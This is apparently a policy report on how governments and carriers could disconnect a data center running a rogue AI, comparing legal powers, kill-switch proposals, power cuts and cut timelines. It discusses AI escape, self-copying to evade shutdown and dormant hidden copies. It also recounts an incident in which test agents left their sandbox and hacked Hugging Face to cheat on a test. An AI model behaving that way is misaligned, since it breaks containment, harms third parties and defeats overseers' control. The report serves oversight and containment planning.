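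American carriers objected to the broadest version of the ban, which would include indirect interconnection, meaning reaching a Chinese carrier through a third company. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, warned that this could end up "effectively walling us off from parts of the world", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trade Groups Don’t Want Broad Interconnection Ban for Chinese Firms* (2026). *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that China Unicom's American subsidiary told the FCC that Chinese-funded carriers are the main gateways for traffic between the two countries. China Unicom has an obvious interest, but CTIA's members are American companies and expect similar disruption.

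On 19 November 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). The vote concerned robocalls and spying and did not change internet routing. A few days later, the FCC was still considering the interconnection ban and a ban on Chinese carriers running American data centers, according to *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

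China's commerce ministry demanded that the FCC reverse the vote and promised measures to protect Chinese interests. In August, it had responded to earlier American restrictions by tightening export controls on drones and sanctioning several American companies. A government that uses licenses against foreign carriers should expect similar retaliation against its own companies.

Revocation is also slow. The FCC opened its case against China Telecom Americas in 2020 and decided it in 2021, and the appeal lasted until December 2022. In 2026 the FCC adopted a faster procedure for national security cases, and it can skip the first warning when public safety requires it. A carrier would still get an order to show cause and a chance to defend itself before the FCC decides. A government that needed a data center offline the same day would have to order the carriers to disconnect it, under emergency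 powers or a court order.

### A cluster in the United States

The US government could reach almost every company that connects a cluster on American soil. If Carrier A is Lumen and Carrier B is Arelion, the government could give both the same order on the same day without Sweden's consent, because Lumen is American and Arelion, a Swedish company, runs its American routers under American law.

The United States can also reach the main suppliers of private links. Converge Digest reports that Lumen, Zayo, Verizon, AT&T and Crown Castle, in that order, led a 2025 ranking of companies that sell leased wavelengths in the United States. All five are American. The main exception is fiber that the cluster's owner laid itself, but the owner would probably be an American company too.

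Other governments could do little if Washington refused to act. Sweden could tell Arelion to disconnect the facility, but its traffic would move to Lumen. Even if every other government gave its own carriers the same order, the five American carriers in CAIDA's top ten could still connect the facility to most of the world. Foreign governments could order networks on their territory to discard the facility's traffic, which would protect their users from direct contact with it.

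### A cluster in the Gulf

The likely local carriers for a cluster in the United Arab Emirates, such as Stargate UAE, are e& and du, the country's two main telecommunications operators. Government investment bodies own a majority of each, and the Emirati government also licenses them and controls the territory where their routers stand. It could therefore cut off the cluster without asking any foreign carrier.

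Global rankings are a poor guide to this kind of control, because a carrier with a modest customer cone can still be the only practical way into its own country. Huffaker, Fontugne and colleagues point out that customer cones and similar global measures miss national differences, and they adapt two of them to individual countries to show which rely heavily on foreign networks.

The United States could act without Emirati help, but the cutoff would be less complete. It could order American carriers to reject the campus's prefixes wherever they connect to e& and du, including at exchanges in Europe. Arelion and Sparkle might do the same under European orders. Tata, PCCW Global and the Chinese carriers could still carry the traffic, as could any network that peers directly with the Emirati operators.

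Washington could act more effectively through the campus's customers. OpenAI is an American company, so a US court could order it to stop using the campus and to close any private links it controls. This would work if the company obeyed, but not if the machines were out of its control, because the model could still use the local carriers. Washington would then need Abu Dhabi to act.

### A cluster in China

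China requires international internet traffic to pass through gateways run by state-approved carriers, chiefly China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, all of which the state controls. Beijing could order them to drop a cluster's prefix at the gateways, which would cut it off from abroad. It could also order them to close the cluster's ports, which would cut it off from users in China as well. China has more control over its carriers than the United States has over its own, because the Chinese state appoints their senior managers and doesn't have to overcome commercial objections.

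A foreign government that wants to isolate a Chinese cluster without Beijing's help is in almost the opposite position. China Telecom and China Unicom both buy transit from Lumen, Cogent and Verizon, and China Unicom also buys it from Orange. The United States could order the three American carriers to reject the cluster's prefix. But the Chinese carriers also run their own networks in Asia and Europe, where they can pass traffic to companies that don't have to follow American orders.

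An FCC ban on interconnection would close the Chinese carriers' direct links with American networks, but a packet from the cluster could still reach an American user through, for example, a carrier in Singapore. To stop that, the FCC would also have to ban indirect connections, and CTIA's warning about losing contact with parts of the world would then apply. A rule that blocked only the cluster's prefix would disrupt ordinary traffic far less, but the cluster's operator could easily evade it by relaying traffic through another Chinese data center.

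## Who has the legal power to order a disconnection?

Carriers A and B would probably want a legal order before they cut off a paying customer. In the United States, officials would have to adapt powers that Congress wrote for wars, foreign threats and ordinary lawsuits. British ministers have a general power over carriers, and Parliament is considering new powers over data centers. Officials in China, Russia and India can give carriers orders without going to court.

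### War powers and sanctions in the United States

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency. The president can close a facility for wire communication only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

A data center's fiber links count as wire, so the stricter condition applies to them. A president could easily defend proclaiming a threat of war if a foreign military were using the AI model. That description would be strained if a company in Texas had lost control of its own software, and the owner's lawyers would argue this in court. The president would have more freedom to act against backup links that use a mobile or satellite network, because those are radio.

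When its condition is met, section 706 could apply to a single carrier port, because it covers any wire facility. The president could sign the proclamation and the order on the same day, but the government would owe the carrier compensation.

Sanctions law works faster against foreign owners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, if he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury can blacklist a foreign company in a day, and American carriers must then stop serving it unless a license exempts them. The law normally wouldn't cover an American company's cluster in the United States.

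In September 2020 the Commerce Department used this law to prohibit American companies from providing transit or peering arranged for the Chinese messaging app WeChat in the United States. A federal judge in California suspended the ban before it took effect, because the app's users had raised serious free-speech questions. Customers of an AI service could make a similar argument, although the government would presumably have stronger evidence of immediate danger.

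### Court orders

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. A court can bind several suppliers at once, as it did with 3FN's carriers. Under the All Writs Act, a court can also require an uninvolved company to help carry out its orders. The Supreme Court upheld such an order in 1977 against a telephone company that had refused to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed.

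The difficulty is finding a legal claim. The FTC could accuse 3FN of knowingly serving criminals, but an AI company that has lost control of a model may not have broken any law. The government would have to base its case on the harm the model was doing and give a judge evidence that the model was causing it. If officials had prepared the papers in advance, they might get an order within a day.

| Power | Main condition | Could it reach Carriers A and B? |
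|---|---|---|
| Section 706, wire | Proclaimed war or threat of war | Yes, the same day |
| Sanctions | Foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property | Yes, if the owner is foreign |
| Restraining order | A legal claim and evidence of imminent harm | Yes, perhaps within a day |

### The kill switch bill in Congress

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that members of both parties introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The article warns that a capable model might resist by copying itself or disabling the switch.

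The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that the Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security use these mechanisms itself. It described the bill as stalled as of 20 September. Neither article mentions a duty on carriers. If the act works as they describe, the department could order OpenAI or Google to stop a model, but would still need one of the older powers to make Carrier A close a port.

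California may adopt its own policy. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel to draft an AI safety guide and told it to consider a kill switch, an idea he had rejected two years earlier when he vetoed a bill.

### Is cutting the power any easier?

Officials who lacked authority over the carriers might turn to the electricity supplier. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper from October 2026, that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power quickly. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the laws governing the power grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Vermeer's remark that stopping an AI in one building could be "trivially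 easy" may be true for the people inside it, but officials outside need legal authority.

The paper arranges the possible responses in a ladder of six steps:

1. The developer or the company using the model detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the model from networks and cancels its passwords voluntarily.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility.
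5. Officials compel transit providers, exchanges and the building's operator to cut its network links.
6. Officials have the electricity cut off.

Colgan and colleagues put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly response. They also identify five ways a power shutdown could fail. Three of these apply differently to network links: trouble finding the AI agent, backup power, and the many legal and institutional uncertainties.

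Officials can't disconnect an agent they can't find. Finding it may be harder than the size of frontier clusters suggests, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. More sites can therefore run one, and those sites are smaller and harder to notice.

Backup power can keep a data center running after it loses the grid, as it did in two recent events that the paper cites, but it can't undo a network cut because it can't restore a withdrawn route.

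Colgan and colleagues call the legal authorities for a compelled network cut "ill-suited, untested, or both", and that uncertainty applies fully to the example facility. They also worry that officials would have to reach many private companies and might miss a path. At the example facility, officials would have to call only four companies, so the lack of clear legal authority would probably cause more delay than contacting them.

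The paper's scenario shows how far contracts could help. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the firm's version. The building's operator could unplug the firm's cables in the meet-me room, but only if it believed whoever reported the break-ins. If its terms resembled Equinix's, it could cite unauthorized access without waiting for a court.

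Colgan and colleagues limit their claim to this middle range of danger. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. They also exclude agents that can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order.

### Britain's proposed shutdown power

In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give British ministers an explicit power to shut down data centers. The bill updates Britain's network security rules and extends them to data centers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported the clause, and that ControlAI's founder argued Britain is not sovereign over AI if it can't stop a threat on its own soil.

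The clause would not have created the power directly. Its text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), let ministers write regulations under which they could order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it ran. Three things had to be true:

- someone's network or information system had been compromised;
- an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it;
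- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

Data center operators would have had to install any equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure channel open to the government and practice regularly. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who decides and neglect how to carry out the decision, but that criticism doesn't fit this clause well. The minister would have had to explain an order to Parliament within seven days. If an operator broke the rules and officials closed the site themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

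However, the clause defined an emergency in terms of AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it arguably would not have covered a model that escaped during pre-release testing.

It also didn't mention carriers. If an operator refused to comply, officials could have taken "any other action necessary to control the risk", which might have included asking Carrier A to close its port, but the clause didn't require Carrier A to agree.

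The minister, Kanishka Narayan, rejected the clause on 16 June 2026 because he thought the bill already covered such cases. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record, he pointed to the bill's power to direct regulated organizations when a compromise of their systems, or the threat of one, endangers national security. Such a direction could require an organization "to cease using and isolate an AI model". Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss the issue further, and Narayan agreed. MPs voted on other proposals that day but not on this one.

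Narayan's answer covers the victim of an attack better than the source. Suppose a model in a data center breaks into a hospital's network. The minister could direct the hospital to isolate the model, since the hospital's systems are compromised. His power to direct the data center would depend on whether its systems counted as compromised even though nothing in them had failed.

By default, the government lays copies of directions before Parliament, but it can withhold them for national security reasons, according to a ministerial letter quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

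### The House of Lords and the carriers

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled a new version of the proposal in the House of Lords in the summer. Their text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), closes the gap over unreleased models by including any AI system that operates from a data center. It also extends the duties to AI companies and sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison for violations. The duty to notify an operator after an emergency closure mistakenly refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on closures.

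Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a legal briefing, reports that the government opposed the amendment, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This objection stopped it in Grand Committee, where the Lords don't vote and one objection blocks an amendment. Its supporters can propose it again at a later stage.

According to the same briefing, the bill covers data centers with at least one megawatt of computing load, or ten megawatts if a company uses the building only for its own needs. Any frontier cluster would qualify, but some smaller sites that could run a copied model would not. Another Kidron amendment would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, include smaller data centers if a failure there could significantly affect the economy or society.

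On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which is meant to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause, probably the same amendment, that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspections could supply the evidence for a shutdown order, but they would not disconnect a data center.

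Ministers have more power over carriers under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, which applies to carriers directly, as new clause 12 did not. Section 132 lets the Secretary of State require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide networks or services, to protect the public or national security, and Ofcom has to comply. The wording seems broad enough to bar Carrier A from serving one customer, though that would be an unusual use of the section.

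None of these British powers could shut down a model running abroad. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) includes this complaint and reports calls for British companies to rely less on foreign technology.

### The European Union, China, Russia and India

EU law gives the European Commission power over AI developers, but member states hold most of the power to give carriers emergency orders. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it or withdraw it from the market, but this would not disconnect a data center. The EU's net neutrality rules normally forbid internet providers from blocking traffic, except to comply with court orders or other legal requirements.

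Germany's 2021 IT security law let its federal cybersecurity agency order telecommunications companies with more than 100,000 customers to restrict or redirect harmful traffic. That threshold covers household providers better than transit carriers, which may have fewer but much larger customers.

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, allows temporary restrictions on communications in particular areas after a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Because the state also owns the main carriers, they are unlikely to refuse such an order.

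Russia has gone furthest in giving its government the technical means to disconnect a network. Under its 2019 "sovereign internet" law, carriers must install filtering equipment that the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. If Roskomnadzor finds a threat to the network, it can take over central management and tell operators how to route traffic. Roskomnadzor could therefore block the example facility's /22 on many Russian networks without asking each carrier.

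India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 comes closest to authorizing the disconnection of a single building. In a public emergency or for public safety, the government can suspend service to or from a particular person or piece of equipment. Rules issued in 2024 limit a suspension to 15 days, require officials to publish their reasons, and require a committee to review the order. Section 706 doesn't guarantee such a specific target or time limit.

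### What control of the gateways permits

A government can cut off networks quickly when carriers accept its authority, as Egypt's did in 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, during mass protests, the country's main internet providers withdrew their routes one after another over about 13 minutes. Renesys, a company that monitored routing, counted roughly 3,500 withdrawn routes and thought the timing suggested a series of phone calls. Vodafone said Egyptian law entitled the authorities to give such orders and that it had to obey.

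One provider, Noor, stayed online until 31 January, and service returned on 2 February. Many observers thought Noor stayed online that long because its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange.

Iran cut off almost all international traffic on 8 January 2026, again during protests, but left most of its IPv4 routes in the global routing table. The state discarded traffic inside networks it controlled, so it could let selected users through. A government with such control could cut off one data center in the same way.

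Both governments were silencing their own populations, and they could act quickly partly because no court could stop them. Even so, the Egyptian shutdown gives a rough idea of how long a lawful cut might take once an order existed, because officials there had to contact about as many companies as serve the example facility.

### Asking another country's carrier

No treaty in force appears to oblige a state to disconnect a data center at another state's request. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets each member cut off private communications that seem dangerous to its security and suspend international service if it notifies the other members. These provisions allow a government to act on its own networks but don't require anyone to help it.

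Cybercrime treaties provide contacts but no disconnection procedure. Members of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention keep a contact point open day and night so that foreign police can ask for data to be preserved or evidence collected. The UN's cybercrime convention, adopted in 2024, provides for a similar network. Officials could use these contacts to deliver an urgent warning about an AI model, but the receiving government would need authority under its own law to order a disconnection.

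The EU has shown that states can agree on faster cross-border orders. Under its 2021 regulation on terrorist content, an authority in one member state can order a hosting company in another to remove material within an hour. The rules don't cover companies that only carry traffic.

Without an agreement of that kind, the US government would have to persuade the Swedish government to order Arelion to act abroad, or ask Arelion directly. A carrier that agreed to a foreign request without an order from its own government could face a claim for breach of contract. It would also have to decide, perhaps in the middle of the night, whether a message from a ministry that had never contacted it before was genuine.

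## What would a disconnection achieve in an AI emergency, and at what cost?

Even if every carrier obeyed an order at once, the result would depend on where the AI system was running and what it had already done outside the building. A complete cut could contain a system that existed only in the example facility, but it would do much less against one that had already copied itself to other computers.

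### One building, outside accounts or copies elsewhere

If the model runs only in the example facility and controls nothing outside it, a complete cut protects the rest of the world for as long as the cut lasts. The model can keep computing and can still talk to people in the building, who could carry out a disk or plug a cable back in. But it can't send a copy of itself over the network or act on outside computers, so responders can take days to examine the machines.

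Responders would first need evidence that no copy of the model had left the site. Carriers count the traffic on their ports, and copying out a one-terabyte model would add about a terabyte to the outgoing total. At a site that serves millions of users, that increase might go unnoticed, especially if the copy left slowly. Carriers can't count traffic on the private link, so responders would also need the owner's records.

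Even if a model runs only in the facility, it may already hold stolen passwords, rented servers and accounts elsewhere. Cutting the connection stops it from sending new instructions, but programs it has started on rented servers keep running, and anyone else who has the passwords can still use them. The victims and service providers would have to change the passwords and close the accounts while the facility was offline, or the model would regain its access when the connection returned. The facility's logs may be the best record of what to close, which is a reason to leave the machines on.

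If copies of the model run elsewhere, a cut stops only the copy in the disconnected data center. That still helps if the data center is much larger than the sites running the others, because copies on a few rented servers can't train a successor or run thousands of agents at once. But the cut may warn the other copies that somebody is looking for them.

Commercial models normally run in several data centers at once, under their owner's control. Cutting off one building is therefore most useful against a model that its developer is still training or testing.

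### RAND's global options

In a RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer assumes that copies of the rogue AI have spread around the world or soon will. He looks for measures the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach, against an AI that threatens the government's survival or large numbers of people. Besides an internet shutdown, he considers nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

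He examines three ways to shut down the internet:

| Target | What the United States would have to do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Make nearly all tier-1 carriers withdraw their routes at once | The AI might set up routes through smaller networks and private links |
| Domain name system | Shut down the 13 root servers, which 12 organizations run | Other servers hold copies of the data, and the AI could use numeric addresses |
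| Exchanges and submarine cables | Send thousands of people to hundreds of sites to disconnect cables | Private links and satellites would still work |

The routing option depends on Washington being able to control foreign carriers, since eight of the 14 usually counted as tier-1 are based abroad. The name-system option looks easier because nine of its 12 operators are American, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. He thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most but not all internet traffic.

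Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organize its removal without the internet.

His pessimism doesn't apply to a single building. He excludes local measures, such as network segmentation and cutting the power to data centers, and says that where officials can identify specific targets, options with less collateral damage would probably be better. To isolate the example facility, the government needs to involve only the companies that supply the building's four main links and any out-of-band link, and the AI can't find another route if no link remains. The objection that a shutdown only contains the AI applies just as much to one building as to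 the whole internet.

### Where a single building fits in response plans

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure responders have to disrupt. Class 0 measures affect at most one facility. Class 1 measures interrupt networks or shut down computing clusters and cloud regions. Class 2 measures shut down power and production so widely that they could harm billions of people.

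Disconnecting the example facility is a Class 0 measure by size, but the example given for Class 0 is an incident that the developer can easily stop without outside help. If the owner refuses to cooperate, a government has to coordinate several companies, which is closer to Class 1. A response plan that gave officials emergency powers only from Class 1 upward could leave them unable to call on carriers to disconnect one building.

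Gruetzemacher expects few incidents that involve just two or three data centers. An incident that spreads beyond one site probably involves many copies or many cooperating agents, so the response would have to expand suddenly. He also describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on machines that people can identify. A network cut would be most useful then.

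Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to hostile systems. In an accident, such as many AI agents reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, an automatic circuit breaker could disconnect them and allow a quick restart, as stock exchanges do when they halt trading. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against a hostile system, officials should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He warns that such a system might hide dormant copies of itself on consumer devices and restart them when restrictions ease, although the copies might run very slowly.

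A carrier can reverse a port closure with one command, which suits a circuit breaker. In a hostile case, however, one engineer could restore service too early, so an order should state who may approve reconnection.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work, is also more optimistic about data centers than about other computers. In an appendix on emergency shutdowns in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it fairly simple to shut down AI systems confined to data centers, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop a system that had spread across personal computers. Last resorts for that case include switching off parts of the electricity grid. Elsewhere in the paper, they see no technological obstacle to restricting AI work at data centers, but they say controls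 on consumer computers don't yet have working prototypes.

RAND has also rehearsed the government's side of such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the principals of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to assess what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response to the president. Officials who suspected one data center would have to make a similar assessment before asking a carrier to disconnect it, and would probably have less evidence of harm.

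### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by finding the solutions. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two exact times come from Hugging Face's forensic report, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

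| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's test environment first reach the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then repairs the affected service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First recorded action of the attack |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recorded action |
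| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

Hugging Face itself contained the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and staff then closed the security flaws, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed passwords. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it responded too slowly that weekend.

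The attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week by the time OpenAI stopped its test runs and quarantined the weights (stored parameters) of the model mainly responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

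A carrier could have done little to help at Hugging Face's end. The agents launched the attack from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). They also used accounts at other public services. A carrier that blocked those services would have cut off their legitimate users, and the agents might have moved to other services.

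Cutting the connection at OpenAI's end in the first hours could have separated the models from the computers they were using elsewhere. Some programs on those computers might have kept running, but the models could no longer have directed them. However, nobody knew where to cut. On 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had attacked it.

OpenAI had a better chance to act than any carrier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. One internal team had seen unauthorized internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI could also stop the tests without interrupting its products, whereas a carrier cutting off the site might have disconnected paying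 customers too, if the site served them.

The agents were trying to get a better test score and don't appear to have prepared for a disconnection. The incident therefore shows little about how a model would behave if it expected someone to cut it off, though it is a good test of how quickly companies identify the source of an attack.

### From decision to confirmed isolation

To estimate how long a cut would take once officials had decided on it, suppose the example facility's private link uses dark fiber, which the lessor has to disconnect by hand, and its out-of-band link uses a mobile network. Officials would then need five companies to act: Carriers A and B, the exchange, the fiber lessor and the mobile company. In the prepared case, the government has a draft order, a list of links and a way for the companies to check that the order is genuine. In the improvised case, it has none of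 these.

| Step | Prepared | Improvised | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish and sign the order | 30 minutes | 24 hours | Assumed |
| Reach all five companies and let them check the order | 15 minutes | 4 hours | Assumed |
| Close the carrier and exchange ports and block the mobile link | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| Get a technician to the private fiber and disconnect it | 2 hours 7 minutes | 6 hours | Prepared: measured at Rogers; improvised: assumed |
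| Test from inside the building | 30 minutes | 2 hours | Assumed |
| **Total** | **3 hours 22 minutes** | **36 hours** | |

The technician sets out once the companies have checked the order. The others close their ports at the same time, so the closures don't add to the total time. Distant routers may take several more minutes to drop the old routes, as in Cloudflare's test, but by then the carriers are discarding the facility's traffic.

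The only part of the total that was measured is the time Rogers staff needed to reach their operations center in 2022. That includes the time they took to notice the outage, so a technician on call might be faster. The 15 minutes estimated for the calls is close to the 13 minutes it took Egypt's main providers to go offline in 2011, but those providers already accepted the government's authority.

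In the prepared case, the public links close after 50 minutes, but the private link stays up for about another two hours, which is more than enough time for a model to copy itself to another site. If officials mainly fear that the model will copy itself, they should send the technician first and have all five companies act in the same minute. If the model is already attacking hospitals, they should close the public links at once and accept the risk that it will copy itself. If the lessor could switch off the private link remotely, officials would not have to make this choice, and the prepared case would take about 80 minutes.

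The Hugging Face attack suggests how much agents might do during these delays. The agents took under 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator control of several groups of machines, according to Willison's timeline. Only the prepared cut would be finished within that time. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 140 actions before a prepared government closed the public links, and more than 4,600 before an improvising one did.

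Detecting the emergency would probably take longer than making the cut, with or without preparation. OpenAI's alert came ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began and 54 days after its agents first reached the internet without permission. Better monitoring could therefore save far more time than the roughly 33 hours saved by preparing for the cut.

### Who bears the cost?

Customers of the AI service would lose access first. If the problem were confined to one building, the owner could move them to its other data centers. If the model itself were dangerous, the owner would have to withdraw it everywhere, including from data centers that were still connected. The interruption would also affect people using other businesses' products built on the model, who might not know the data center exists.

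Disconnecting the example facility would not affect unrelated customers, because it shares its addresses with nobody. In the cloud region described earlier, blocking the whole shared /16 would cut off thousands of unrelated customers. The choice of which addresses to block could therefore matter more to the public than the decision to disconnect.

If the facility had 100,000 AI chips that normally earned $2 an hour each, a day offline would cost the owner $4.8 million in revenue. If customers together lost three times as much, the total would be about $19 million a day. If officials thought there was a 5% chance that the emergency was real, a one-day cut would be worth its cost if it would prevent more than about $380 million in damage in a real emergency. These figures are illustrative, and they leave out harm that is hard to price, such as a delayed diagnosis at a hospital that relied on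 the model.

On these assumptions, mistakenly cutting off one site would do tolerable damage. A mistaken global shutdown would be a disaster, and Gruetzemacher advises against automatic triggers for the most drastic measures partly because of false alarms. A government could therefore disconnect one building on much weaker evidence than it would need for anything in Vermeer's paper. But officials may use these orders against companies they merely dislike, because they would face few consequences, so each order should expire after a few days unless a court extends it.

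Unless officials left a management link open, a cut would also lock out the engineers who supervise the servers remotely, and the staff in the building would have to do their work. If only a few technicians were there at night, they might be unable to examine thousands of servers before the order expired.

### Cutting the power instead

A power cut stops the computation as well as the traffic. A model that was only disconnected could continue a training run or plan what to do when service returned. A power cut also works without a list of network links. Carriers would miss a hidden satellite terminal or a private cable, but neither would be of use once the servers and routers were off.

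Because of backup power, the electricity supplier can't guarantee a prompt shutdown. If the example facility had diesel for 48 hours, its model could keep running for two days after the supplier disconnected it, and would stay online throughout if the network were still up. The loss of grid power might also warn the model that officials were acting. The prepared network cut would take less than four hours.

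Some sites may run on their own gas turbines all the time, which would leave the grid operator with nothing to switch off. Officials could ask the gas company to close a valve, but they would need legal authority over another supplier, and diesel generators could still take over. The site's operator could switch off the servers whatever their source of power. Colgan and colleagues also treat a power cut as the last resort.

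Power cuts can also destroy evidence, because servers lose whatever is in their working memory, which may include the model's latest instructions and a record of the accounts it was using. The weights would probably survive on disk, so the model could start again when power returned unless someone had removed it, just as it could resume its activity when a carrier reopened a port. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centers restart in a special diagnostic mode and stay in it until responders have checked them.

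The better sequence at the example facility is to close the network links first, save the logs, and then have staff shut the servers down in order. Officials should cut the power and disable the generators immediately if they find a link they can't close or have reason to think the model is doing dangerous work inside the building. If the staff refused to help and the campus had its own turbines and fiber, police would have to enter the site to cut the links or the power quickly.
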